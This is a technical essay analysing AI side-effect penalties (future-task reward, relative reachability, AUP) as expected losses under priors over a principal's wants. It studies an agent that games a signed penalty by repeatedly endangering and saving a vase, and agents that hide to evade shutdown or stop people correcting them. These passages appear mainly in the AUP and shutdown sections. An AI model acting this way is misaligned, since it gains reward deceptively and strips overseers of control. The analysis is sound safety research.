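The two-task process directly supports the next-task reading, and the match is exact at β = 1. Rohin Shah explained the method the same way in his Alignment Newsletter, saying that people will at some point choose a new task at random and give it to the agent. The proof of Theorem 2.9 also works if a known reward r replaces R̄, because it uses that term only as a reward that the agent collects until the reveal.

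The true-reward reading needs candidate rewards whose average is r. Each candidate could be r plus a single extra goal, which makes the mean reward r plus a constant. After the reveal, however, the agent has to pursue r and the extra goal together. If r rewards staying on the far side and the extra goal is back at the door, the agent cannot get the maximum from both, so the value of the combined reward is lower than the sum of the two separate values. The future-task reward averages only the values of the extra goals, so it does not account for this conflict.

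The two readings differ on what counts as harm. Krakovna said on AXRP that in a throwaway environment, where nobody will want anything after the agent has crossed the room, it would not matter whether the vase broke. That follows from the next-task reading. On the other reading, the principal may already care about the vase, so breaking it can be a loss even if there is no later task. Similarly, if the agent wakes a child who falls asleep again before the next task starts, every later task is as easy as before. The future-task reward therefore hardly changes, but the principal may still have wanted quiet.

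An older penalty can also be read as a prior over the next task. Some methods reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state, and Krakovna and colleagues show that this is the future-task reward when F puts all its probability on the task of returning there. An agent with that prior is certain that the principal will next ask it to put everything back. Once it has broken an egg to make an omelette, it can no longer do so, and has no reason to be careful about anything else. Krakovna and colleagues note that breaking the egg and setting the kitchen on fire would receive the same auxiliary reward.

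### Why the agent takes the food away

A uniform prior avoids that problem but creates another, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate in an environment with two states. In x₀ there is food on a plate, and in x₁ the plate is empty. (The food is added here for illustration.) The agent starts in x₀. If it does nothing, a person eats the food and the state permanently becomes x₁. The agent can instead hold on to the plate and stay in x₀.

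In x₀, the task with goal x₀ is worth 1 and the task with goal x₁ is worth γ, because the agent can let go of the plate at any time. In x₁, the task with goal x₀ is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. Set r to zero, so that the agent earns only the bonus. Both policies earn the same at step 0, and from then on their totals are:

$$\text{do nothing: } \gamma\beta F(1) \qquad\qquad \text{hold the plate: } \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

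Holding the plate is better than doing nothing whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99 and equal odds, this condition becomes 0.5 > 0.005, so it holds easily. The totals are 0.985β for holding the plate and 0.495β for doing nothing. The agent would leave the food alone only if it assigned the task with goal x₀ a probability below about 1%.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. Formally, an auxiliary reward creates one if the baseline policy is not optimal from the initial state when the task reward is zero. This agent takes someone's lunch even though it has no task and should therefore do nothing.

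The agent's calculation is correct. Holding the plate delays the empty-plate task by one step, which reduces that task's value by 1%, but it keeps the food task possible. Any Bayesian agent that held this prior and valued only the next task would do the same. The agent protects the food for the same reason it protects the vase: an option is worth the same whether the agent or somebody else is about to remove it. Subtracting the value of doing nothing, as in Proposition 3.3, takes 0.495β from both totals and leaves the choice unchanged.

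If the behaviour is wrong, the beliefs or the reward behind it must be wrong. Setting r to zero gives the person's lunch no value in itself. The uniform prior also ignores what the person's behaviour reveals about their wants. Someone who reaches for the food probably wants to eat it and is unlikely to ask, a minute later, for it to be back on the plate. The delayed specification game rules out this inference by assumption.

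The problem could go well beyond food. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, added on Krakovna's behalf that an agent with an interference incentive may try to control its surroundings so that nothing changes and people cannot use up any options, at the expense of human autonomy.

### The baseline filter as a restricted prior

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by changing when a later task pays. Suppose that the agent has reached state s after T steps. They run the baseline policy from the initial state for T steps too, and call the result s′. They then imagine two agents pursuing the same task i, the real one from s and a reference agent from s′. Whichever agent reaches the goal first waits there, and the task pays only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, the value of the task is

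$$V^*_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(n,n')}\big]$$

In a deterministic environment this equals min(V\*_i(s), V\*_i(s′)), so the agent gets no extra reward for doing better on a task than it would have done by default.

In the food example, the reference agent is in x₁ from step 1 onwards and can never reach x₀, so the task with goal x₀ is worth nothing to either policy. The agent now earns 0.490β for holding the plate and 0.495β for doing nothing, so it lets the person eat. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment no policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy. The proof uses the fact that max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that their definition specifies which policy should come first when there is no task, but does not rank the others. Krakovna agreed that the ranking could matter once the agent has a task and has to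 depart from the baseline.

The filter also has a simple meaning as a prior if each task is either possible or impossible and speed doesn't matter. (This calculation comes from no source.) Every V\*_i is then 0 or 1, and the smaller of two such numbers is their product. The filtered average becomes

$$\sum_i F(i)\min\big(V^*_i(s),V^*_i(s')\big) = \sum_i \big[F(i)\,V^*_i(s')\big]\,V^*_i(s)$$

The bracket is the original prior with the probability set to 0 for every task that has become impossible by default. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks, three of which need the food. From the step when the person would have eaten it, those three have probability 0 and the other seven keep a probability of 0.1 each. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that the principal asks for nothing. Rescaling the seven probabilities to add up to 1 would make the bonus 10/7 times as large from that step on,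 and could change how the agent weighs it against the current task.

The agent cannot influence which tasks the filter removes, because the baseline run starts from the initial state, not the agent's current state. The filter therefore gives each step its own fixed prior over tasks, and an agent that maximizes the filtered reward still maximizes an expected value.

Discounting breaks this equivalence. In the room, the reference agent stays in front of the vase, two steps from the window, so the agent's credit for the window task cannot exceed 0.81. The table shows the ratio of filtered to ordinary value. To match a prior, this ratio would have to be the same for the task wherever the agent stands.

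| State | Ordinary value of the window task | Filtered value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First square of the detour | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1.00 |
| On the broken vase | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.90 |
| Far side | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.81 |

The filter now affects how the agent compares the two routes. At β = 1, it raises the advantage of the detour from 0.155 to 0.171, whereas the baseline in Proposition 3.3 left the margin unchanged. The discrepancy shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the lowest ratio in the table would be 0.98, so a restricted prior is a good approximation as long as the goals are only a few steps away. The reading can be made exact by changing the tasks as well as the prior, but the principal would then have to gain nothing from a completed task until the reference agent could also have completed it, which would be a strange preference.

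In the deterministic case, the filtered reward creates the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. That penalty averages the loss of reachability over all states compared with a baseline, and ignores gains. The incentives match because the penalty equals V\*_i(s′) minus the minimum, averaged over tasks, and the agent cannot affect V\*_i(s′).

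Ignoring gains prevents the agent from making up for the loss of one option by creating another. Under an ordinary prior, an agent breaks even if it destroys one option and creates another of equal probability and value. The filter gives no credit for the new option, because it was not available by default, so the agent loses reward. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that penalizing lost empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, would not discourage such swaps.

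### Would a principal's wants follow the default?

Read as a belief, the restricted prior implies that the principal will never ask for anything that would have become impossible without the agent. This is reasonable in the food example, because the person who removes the option is the one whose wants matter. It is much less reasonable when an accident removes the option. If a fire would destroy a house unless the agent intervened, the agent earns no bonus for putting it out, although the owner presumably still wants the house.

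Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), explained in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline is meant to avoid penalizing the agent for effects it did not cause. It shows what happens by default, not what should happen. If somebody dies while an agent is switched off, she argued, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a principle about responsibility, and Krakovna and colleagues did not offer the filter as a theory of what people want. The principle can still produce the same behaviour as a restricted prior, even when nobody would hold that prior as a belief.

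The difference shows up when the task is to prevent the default outcome. In an example from the 2018 paper, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks by default, the filter keeps tasks that need it broken and removes those that need it whole. Once the vase is off the belt, the remaining broken-vase tasks take a few steps longer than they would by default, which slightly reduces the agent's bonus. The agent can recover the loss by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues now recommend rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, so that r makes up for what the restricted prior leaves out.

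Random events cause a further problem. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Suppose again that tasks are either possible or impossible, and that random events in the real run and the baseline run are independent. The following calculation is not taken from a source. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both runs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it stops the person, the vase is certain to survive in the real run, so the probability that it survives in both rises to 0.9. The agent therefore gains by interfering, even with the filter in place.

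If both runs share the same chance events, the incentive disappears. Doing nothing and stopping the person both score 0.9, and breaking the vase scores 0. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, so that both runs share them, but they say it is unclear how that would work outside a simulation. The agent would have to believe that the principal wants the vase only in the cases where the person was never going to knock it over. In a real room, an agent that has just stopped someone at the door cannot find out whether that person would have knocked it over.

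## Matching attainable utility preservation to an expected loss

By 2022, Turner and colleagues had not derived AUP from the delayed specification game. They also called the choice of baseline, and the choice of whether to count all changes, only decreases or absolute changes, "more of an art than a science".

No such derivation seems to have appeared between 2023 and 2026. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a theorem about an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, which are deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (the AUP penalty) and doing its task. If the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy waits for the human and leaves the switch alone. The proof relies on the gaps between the weights and does not assume any specific auxiliary utilities, so it implies nothing about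 what the agent believes the principal wants.

The natural target for a match is Proposition 3.3, which rewrites the solution of the game as mean reward minus a weighted expected loss.

| Term | Delayed specification game | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before the reveal | Mean reward under the prior | Stated reward |
| Average over | All rewards in the prior | n auxiliary rewards |
| Comparison | A separate do-nothing run from the initial state | The no-op from the current state |
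| Gains in attainable utility | Offset losses | Cost as much as losses |
| Discount factor | (1 − p)γ before the reveal, γ after it | γ throughout |
| Weight | p/(1 − p) | λ, which the designer chooses |

The penalty term has to be an expected loss before it matters whether the stated reward can serve as a mean reward or what reveal probability λ implies. The comparison with the no-op causes little trouble, but the treatment of gains prevents the penalty from matching an expected loss.

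### Adding up the comparisons

Removing the absolute value from AUP's penalty and reversing the penalty's sign gives the agent, at each step, the stated reward plus λ times the average of Q\*_i(s,a) − Q\*_i(s,no-op). The agent's reward then falls when it loses attainable utility and rises when it gains some.

Suppose that the no-op leaves the state unchanged, as it does in the room. Doing nothing then wastes one step and has no other effect. Let V\*_𝒟 be the average optimal value over the auxiliary rewards. For an agent that moves from s_t to s_{t+1}, the average difference is γ(V\*_𝒟(s_{t+1}) − V\*_𝒟(s_t)), because the reward of the present step is the same for both actions and cancels. Over a whole run, the discounted differences add up to

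$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\gamma\big(V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{t+1}) - V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t)\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t) \;-\; V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_0)$$

(This calculation and the later ones are mine, except where the text names a source.) Each state after the first appears twice on the left, with weight γ^t as the end of one step and −γ^{t+1} as the start of the next, so its total weight is (1 − γ)γ^t. The last term on the right is the same for every policy because every policy starts in s₀.

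The signed agent therefore maximizes the stated reward plus λ(1 − γ)V\*_𝒟(s) at every step. This sum has the same form as R′, the reward that solves the delayed specification game, but the discount factors still differ. If the agent plans with (1 − p)γ and keeps γ for the auxiliary rewards, the terms cancel in the same way, and p and γ determine the one value of λ that makes the match exact.

The room gives a check. The auxiliary rewards are again the flowers and the window, each worth 1 on completion, and γ is 0.9.

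| Total over the run | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reward | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| Signed changes | −0.247 | 0.062 |
| Absolute changes, as in AUP | 0.409 | 0.135 |

The signed agent takes the detour once λ is above about 0.50, and the AUP agent once λ is above about 0.56, so the two behave nearly the same on this choice of route.

In the original 2019 version of AUP, Turner and colleagues also divided the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility after a no-op, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards would not matter. This makes the penalty relative to the agent's current total. If the total falls from 10 to 5, the penalty is 0.5. In a signed version, rising from 5 back to 10 would add a reward of 1, so the agent could gain 0.5 overall by damaging its own abilities and repairing them. The terms cancel only if the divisor stays fixed for the whole run.

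### When the world moves by itself

The state often changes even when the agent takes a no-op, because other things in the environment keep changing. AUP's stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at each step, so in these environments the summed penalties no longer match the expected loss.

In one example, a vase is on a conveyor belt, one step from the end, where it will fall and break. A single auxiliary reward is 1 once the vase is safely off the belt. Its attainable utility is 1 when the vase is off the belt, 0.9 when the vase is on the belt and the agent can still save it, and 0 when the vase is broken. The signed agent earns 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.90 for saving the vase, since the no-op would have let it break. The agent loses only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 for putting the vase back, since it could still save the vase afterwards. An agent that saves the vase once and stops earns 0.90 in total,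 while one that keeps putting the vase back and saving it again earns 4.31.

No principal with these wants would ask for that. The extra reward comes from a term, absent in the static case, that adds at each step the amount by which the agent's average ability would have fallen without its help. The agent therefore gains reward from being in states where something is about to break.

AUP never rewards the agent for a change, so an AUP agent cannot make this gain. It does share the second fault, since it gives a penalty of 0.09 for putting a safe vase on the belt and no penalty for letting it fall afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues described this fault in 2018. It arises because the baseline also contains a broken vase by the time the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues had a similar case in which an agent disables its off switch shortly before a shutdown. With an auxiliary reward of 1 per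 step for staying on, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 in their experiments. The version of AUP that used this comparison failed their off-switch test for that reason.

Both groups repaired the comparison with rollouts. A rollout follows the world forward from a state while the agent does nothing, so that delayed damage has time to appear. Turner and colleagues compared attainable utilities at the end of a rollout that ran to the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over every later step instead, with weights that shrink by γ each time. Write N(s) for the state that a no-op produces from s. Applied to the average optimal value, their rollout value RV is the discounted average of V\*_𝒟 along the do-nothing path from s, so it satisfies

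$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s) + \gamma\,RV(N(s))$$

Now let the signed agent earn γ(RV(s_{t+1}) − RV(N(s_t))) at each step. Substituting for γRV(N(s_t)) and adding up gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\gamma\big(RV(s_{t+1}) - RV(N(s_t))\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t) - RV(s_0)$$

The right-hand side has the same first term as in the static case. RV(s₀) is again the same for every policy and equals (1 − γ) times the discounted average optimal value of the do-nothing run from the initial state. The total is therefore −(1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the expected losses in Proposition 3.3. In a random world, the same equations hold for expected values. On the belt, putting the vase back now carries a penalty of 0.82. The agent earns 0.86 by repeating the cycle, less than the 0.90 it earns by saving the vase once.

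As long as gains offset losses, the agent therefore behaves the same way with a stepwise baseline with full rollouts, a separate do-nothing run or the starting state. Turner and colleagues had attached a different assumption to each baseline: the environment begins in good order for the true reward (starting state), natural processes put it in good order (do-nothing run), or those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does (stepwise). For a signed penalty with full rollouts, none of these assumptions affects what the agent does.

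The signed penalty that allows the agent's Bayesian reading also gives it an incentive to interfere, whichever baseline it uses. In the food example, with γ at 0.99 and equal odds on the two tasks, the agent earns about 0.49, before scaling by λ, for each step it holds the plate. For the same step, a penalty on decreases alone would be about 0.005, and AUP's penalty is about 0.50. The stepwise baseline prevents interference only when combined with a rule that withholds credit for gains.

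### Charging for gains

Let x_i be the change in attainable utility for auxiliary reward i, compared with the no-op. Let L be the average of the losses and G the average of the gains, both as positive numbers and both taken over all n auxiliary rewards. The expected loss is L − G, whereas AUP charges

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i| = L + G = (L - G) + 2G$$

The AUP penalty equals the expected loss plus twice the average gain. Suppose an agent could get 10 from each of three auxiliary rewards, and an action changes these values to 12, 9 and 9. The losses and the gains both average 2/3 across the three rewards. The expected loss is the average loss minus the average gain, which is 0, so a Bayesian agent with equal weights on the three rewards is indifferent to the action. The AUP penalty is 4/3.

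The extra term can reverse the ranking of two actions. If one action raises all three values from 10 to 12 and another lowers them all to 9, AUP penalizes the improvement by 2 and the damage by 1. An agent with no other reason to prefer either would choose the damaging action.

When an action produces only losses, the absolute value makes no difference. The first step of the shortcut in the room comes close to this, with losses averaging 0.328 and gains averaging 0.041, so the expected loss is 0.288 and the AUP penalty is 0.369. Breaking things usually causes mostly losses, which helps explain why AUP often behaves as a Bayesian agent would. The two behave differently when the agent moves towards something useful or picks up a tool. If λ is above about 4.9, the AUP agent in the room never crosses, because the penalty for getting nearer the window on the safe route exceeds the value of crossing,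 whereas the signed agent crosses by the detour however large λ becomes.

A middle option is to penalize losses and ignore gains, as relative reachability does. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and AUP in one general form, with a function that summarizes each difference in value. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a stepwise no-op baseline with an average of only the negative changes. The penalty is then L, which is still the expected loss plus the expected gain. In the example of 12, 9 and 9, L is 2/3.

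Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from AUP and found the same policies as with AUP in two gridworlds. This result does not support reading AUP as an expected loss, because their formula kept the minus sign in front of the signed change. It therefore penalized increases in attainable utility and rewarded decreases, which is the opposite of what Proposition 3.3 does.

### Looking for another prior

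Weighting the auxiliary rewards unequally does not make AUP match an expected loss. Suppose an action leaves every candidate reward at least as attainable as the no-op would, and makes some of them more attainable. If the true reward is revealed right after the action and the two options earn the same in the meantime, no prior over those candidates makes the no-op the better choice. Yet AUP prefers the no-op whenever the auxiliary rewards are those candidates. AUP penalizes the gains, while an expected loss counts them in the action's favor. No choice of weights removes this difference in sign, because probabilities are never negative.

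Negative weights suggest a subtler attempt. The absolute value treats x and −x alike, so a prior that treats R and −R alike might seem to produce it. The principal would then be as likely to want something as to want its opposite. This would work if the attainable utility of −R were simply the negative of the attainable utility of R, but the agent chooses a new policy for each reward:

$$V^*_{-R}(s) = \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = -\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

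The attainable utility of −R is minus the lowest total of R that the agent could bring about. Averaging this with the attainable utility of R gives half the difference between the highest and lowest totals. An agent with this prior tries to make that difference as large as possible.

Suppose the agent can achieve at most 10 and at least 0 on R, and a tool would raise the maximum to 12. Under the symmetric prior, the tool raises the average optimal value from 5 to 6, so the Bayesian agent would give up as much as 1 unit of later value to get it. With R and −R as auxiliary rewards, taking the tool changes the attainable value by 2 for R and 0 for −R, so AUP penalizes taking it by the average, 1.

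### The absolute value as a worst case

The sum of absolute changes does have an exact interpretation, which comes from robust optimization instead of Bayesian averaging. Give each change a weight w_i between −1 and 1 and let an adversary choose the weights. Then

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i| = \min_{-1\le w_i\le 1}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

The weight w_i describes how a change in the agent's ability to pursue reward i affects the principal. At 1, a gain for the agent is an equal gain for the principal, and at −1 it is an equal loss. The adversary sets the weight to 1 when the agent's ability falls and to −1 when it rises, so either change harms the principal. An AUP agent acts as though it did not know which weight applies and always prepared for the worse one.

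The other penalties correspond to narrower ranges of weights. The last column uses the three values that each start at 10 and change to 12, 9 and 9, respectively.

| Penalty | Charge | Range of each weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | L − G | Exactly 1 | 0 |
| Decreases only | L | 0 to 1 | 2/3 |
| AUP | L + G | −1 to 1 | 4/3 |

Penalizing only decreases suits a designer who thinks the agent's abilities may be useless to the principal but never harmful. The signed version assumes the abilities are always useful. This is true in the delayed specification game because the agent pursues the true reward as soon as it learns what that reward is.

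Ordinary uncertainty about the weights does not lead to AUP. If w_i is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its mean is zero, so a Bayesian agent that can't influence or learn the sign ignores the corresponding change in attainable utility. AUP penalizes both gains and losses in full, so its caution must come from assuming the worst sign, not from the probability of each sign.

Turner and colleagues suggested a different kind of robustness, in that they saw existing penalties as producing prefix policies that are fairly insensitive to the prior $\mathcal{D}$. Taking the worst case over priors gives yet another formula, in which the penalty is the largest single loss, or zero if there are no losses. An adversary who could pick any probabilities for the three auxiliary rewards would put all the probability on one of the rewards that fell from 10 to 9, for a penalty of 1. An action that improved every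 value would never be penalized. AUP agents may well perform acceptably under many priors, but aiming for this robustness does not lead to the absolute value.

The adversary in AUP also has unusual freedom because it can change the weights at every step. On the detour, the agent moves away from the window and then approaches it. AUP penalizes moving away as if the principal needed the agent near the window, then penalizes coming back as if the agent's being there did harm. If the adversary had to choose one weight per auxiliary reward for the whole run, the detour's penalty would be 0.062 instead of 0.135. The shortcut's penalty would still be 0.409, because its loss and its gains are on different auxiliary rewards.

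### Shutdown and the model of the principal

Turner and colleagues penalized gains for a practical reason, which was to ensure that the principal could still correct the agent. They acknowledged that the choice looks odd, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at serving the correct reward. But suppose the agent predicts that the principal will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory instead, it stays active and can still pursue its auxiliary rewards, so its attainable utility is higher than after the no-op. A penalty on decreases would not penalize hiding, and the signed version would reward it.

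AUP penalizes the absolute value of the change in attainable utility, so both gains and losses count. When shutdown is the default, an agent that avoids it gains attainable utility, and the penalty on that gain gives it a reason to accept shutdown. AUP also gives the agent no reason to switch itself off when staying on is the default, because it penalizes the resulting loss of attainable utility.

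However, AUP has no term for the principal or for corrections, so it penalizes evading shutdown in the same way as walking towards a window. The designer must choose a λ high enough to discourage the evasion but low enough to allow the walk.

The alternative is to include the worry in the model of the principal. In the delayed specification game, the agent can't delay the reveal by hiding. Turner and colleagues warned in 2022 that this assumption may fail in practice, because an agent seeking POWER may stop people from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach it. If the chance of a reveal depends on the state, a Bayesian agent takes this into account. In the earlier version of the room, the principal may like or dislike flowers, with p at 0.1. On the far side with the vase intact, the agent expects 1 for being across and another 0.21 from learning the principal's taste. If it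 moves permanently out of reach, it keeps the 1 but loses the 0.21, so it has a reason to stay where the principal can find it.

Staying reachable has this benefit when the principal comes to explain something, but not when the principal only switches the agent off, since the agent then has nothing further to do. The Off-Switch Game, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarizes, handles the second case by treating the shutdown as information. A robot that is unsure of the human's utility can have a reason to leave the switch working if it takes the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about that utility. It loses this reason once it is sure that it knows better. The absolute value, by contrast, requires no beliefs about the human, which is an advantage if those beliefs would have been wrong.

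Nayebi treats the worries separately without relying on the agent's uncertainty. His agent has one utility for deferring to the human and another that falls with any change in the probability that the off switch works. Both carry more weight than the AUP penalty, so protecting the correction channel no longer depends on AUP alone. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options, while the principal's abilities may matter more.

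### Averaging and pessimism in language model training

Research on language models has run into the same gap between averaging and caution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to score answers from people's preferences, and developers then train a language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. The scores are unreliable in places, and the language model may learn to exploit the errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, asked what single number should replace the score r of an answer when the reward model gives a whole distribution of possible scores. They derived two answers:

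$$\tilde r_{\text{Bayes}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] \qquad\qquad \tilde r_{\text{robust}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here β is the weight on staying close to the original model, not the β of the future-task reward. The Bayesian formula is never below the mean score, so uncertainty raises an answer's score. In the robust formula, an adversary shifts the distribution towards low scores but incurs a penalty for departing from what the reward model implies, and the result is never above the mean. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β is 1, the mean is 1, the Bayesian formula gives 1.43 and the robust formula gives 0.57.

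The increase depends on the assumption that e^{r/β} is the probability that an answer is optimal, which Hahami and colleagues make after shifting all scores so that the highest is zero. This exponential gives extra weight to high scores. An agent that maximizes expected reward would use the mean instead, so uncertainty would make it neither bolder nor more cautious. Neither kind of Bayesian averaging lowers the score of an uncertain answer, so Hahami and colleagues use the adversary to get the pessimism they want.

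The robust formula also yields AUP's penalty as a limiting case. Suppose a change of size x in the agent's ability either helps or harms the principal by that amount, with equal odds, so the mean effect is zero. The robust formula gives −β log cosh(x/β), which is −1.33 for x = 2 and β = 1. As β shrinks and the adversary becomes stronger, this approaches −2, which matches AUP's penalty for a change of 2 in either direction. With the same odds, the Bayesian formula gives +1.33, which would reward the agent for changing its abilities in either direction.

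## Reading off the prior: what wants the auxiliary rewards represent

For damage such as a broken vase, the case that matters most for side effects, AUP's penalty is close to an expected loss, so its auxiliary rewards can still serve there as a prior over what the principal wants. The future-task reward has its own prior, which also treats every state alike but describes a principal with very different wants.

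Krakovna and colleagues draw one state at random as the goal. A principal with this want values only one exact arrangement of the world. Turner and colleagues give each state its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A principal with these wants has a separate opinion about every arrangement, so even if we know they love the room with the vase intact and the lamp on, we can't tell how they feel about it with the lamp off. Under a third natural prior, the reward is a sum of features, such as "vase intact", with random weights. A principal with these wants likes or dislikes having the vase intact whether the lamp is on or off.

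### Breaking a vase under three priors

Take a world with a vase and ten other yes-or-no features, such as whether a lamp is on or a door is open. It has 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. The agent can switch the ten features back and forth as it likes, and it can break the vase but not mend it, which leaves 1,024 states within reach. Suppose also that the agent is patient, so that distance costs it nothing, and that it can stay in any state it reaches. Its attainable utility per step is then the reward of the best state it can reach. (The calculations here and below come from no source, except where the text names one.)

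With n reachable states, the average optimal value per step under the first two priors is

$$\text{one goal state: } \frac{n}{|S|} \qquad\qquad \text{independent uniform rewards: } \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first is the chance that the goal is among the reachable states. The second is the expected value of the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Under the third prior, each feature has a weight of +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the weight counts only when the feature's answer is yes. The agent sets features with positive weights to yes and the others to no, so each feature it controls is worth 1/2 on average. Once a vase is broken, its feature stays at no and is worth 0.

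| Prior | Vase whole | Vase broken | Loss | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Feature weights | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

Under both of the first two priors, breaking the vase makes the principal's favourite state unreachable half the time. When that happens, the best of the remaining 1,024 states is worth nothing under the goal-state prior, but under independent uniform rewards it is on average only about 0.001 worse than the favourite.

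Krakovna and colleagues defended their simple goals by arguing that complicated tasks often break down into simple ones. If the agent avoids breaking two vases, for example, it can also do a task that needs both. This is a good argument about which abilities the prior covers, but it doesn't show how much each ability is worth, which is mostly where the three priors differ.

A designer could multiply the 0.0005 by a thousand by raising the penalty weight, but no weight can change the relative size of two losses under the same prior. Suppose the agent then ruins nine of the other features too, leaving each stuck at no, so that it can reach only two states.

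| Prior | Loss from the vase alone | Loss from all ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal state | 0.5 | 0.999 | 2 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.0005 | 0.333 | 683 |
| Feature weights | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Under the goal-state prior, each breakage adds half as much penalty as the one before, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to be careful with what is left. Under independent uniform rewards, each adds about twice as much as the one before until few states remain. Only the feature prior penalizes every breakage equally. Most people who own ten things would presumably say that losing all of them is about ten times as bad as losing one, so the feature prior seems closest to what a real principal wants.

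The losses in the second row are tiny because the rewards are uniformly distributed; independence alone would not make them so small. If the independent rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of n states is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average, which is 8.20 with the vase whole. Breaking the vase lowers this by 0.69, or about 8%, and most later breakages lower it by about the same amount. These losses are larger because the exponential distribution occasionally produces a state that the principal wants far more than any other. Both distributions make every ranking of the 2,048 states equally likely, so the two priors differ only in how strongly the principal prefers some states to others.

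### Short horizons

The loss under independent uniform rewards is less negligible for a real agent, which needs time to reach other states. Suppose each change to a feature takes one step and the agent has time for only one more change before it has to stay put. With the vase whole, it can choose among 12 states, the present one and the 11 that differ from it in one feature. With the vase broken, it can choose among 11. The loss is 12/13 − 11/12 = 0.0064, 13 times the patient agent's loss. With time for two changes, the agent can choose among 67 states if the vase is whole and 56 if it is broken, and the loss is 0.0028. Discounting has a similar effect, since an agent that cares mainly about the next few steps has few states worth considering and loses more when one becomes unreachable.

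AUP can't make much use of this, because it penalizes absolute changes. Flipping the lamp does no harm, since the agent can flip it back, but it replaces ten of the twelve states that are one change away. As a result, attainable value rises for some auxiliary rewards and falls for others. The absolute change, averaged over many auxiliary rewards, is 0.067 for flipping the lamp and 0.073 for breaking the vase, so AUP would barely distinguish the two. The expected loss does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the lamp and 0.0064 for the vase.

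Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect in their gridworlds. When γ was low, the auxiliary values depended on the agent's immediate surroundings, so moving at all incurred a substantial penalty. In one environment the best γ was about 0.996, which discounts a reward 250 steps away to 37% of its full value.

### The same room in more detail

All three calculations depend on what counts as a state. Suppose the designer also records how the shards lie on the floor, using seven yes-or-no features that apply only when the vase is broken. The agent can arrange the shards in any of the 128 ways. There are still 1,024 states with a whole vase, but now 131,072 with a broken one.

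| Prior | Loss, shards not recorded | Loss, shards recorded |
|---|---|---|
| One goal state | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.0005 | 0.00000006 |
| Feature weights | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The room and its owner are the same in both columns, but under the goal-state prior the principal now almost certainly wants some particular arrangement of shards. The feature prior looked the most sensible before, but it does no better. Under it, the principal prefers the whole vase only if they like it and dislike all seven facts about the shards, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Otherwise the agent does at least as well by breaking the vase and arranging the pieces.

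Krakovna raised the same worry about the physical world, where she expected random utility functions to mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. She noted that an agent that could not perceive the molecules would avoid the problem, but that some things that are hard to perceive matter a great deal, such as poisonous gas in the room.

In the room, irrelevant detail can even make the penalty favor breaking the vase. Suppose each step permanently disturbs one speck of dust, and the feature prior assigns each speck a weight of +1 or −1, as it does for the vase. The two extra steps of the detour then add 2 × ½ = 1 to the penalty for lost control over dust, while breaking the vase adds ½, so an agent with this prior breaks the vase.

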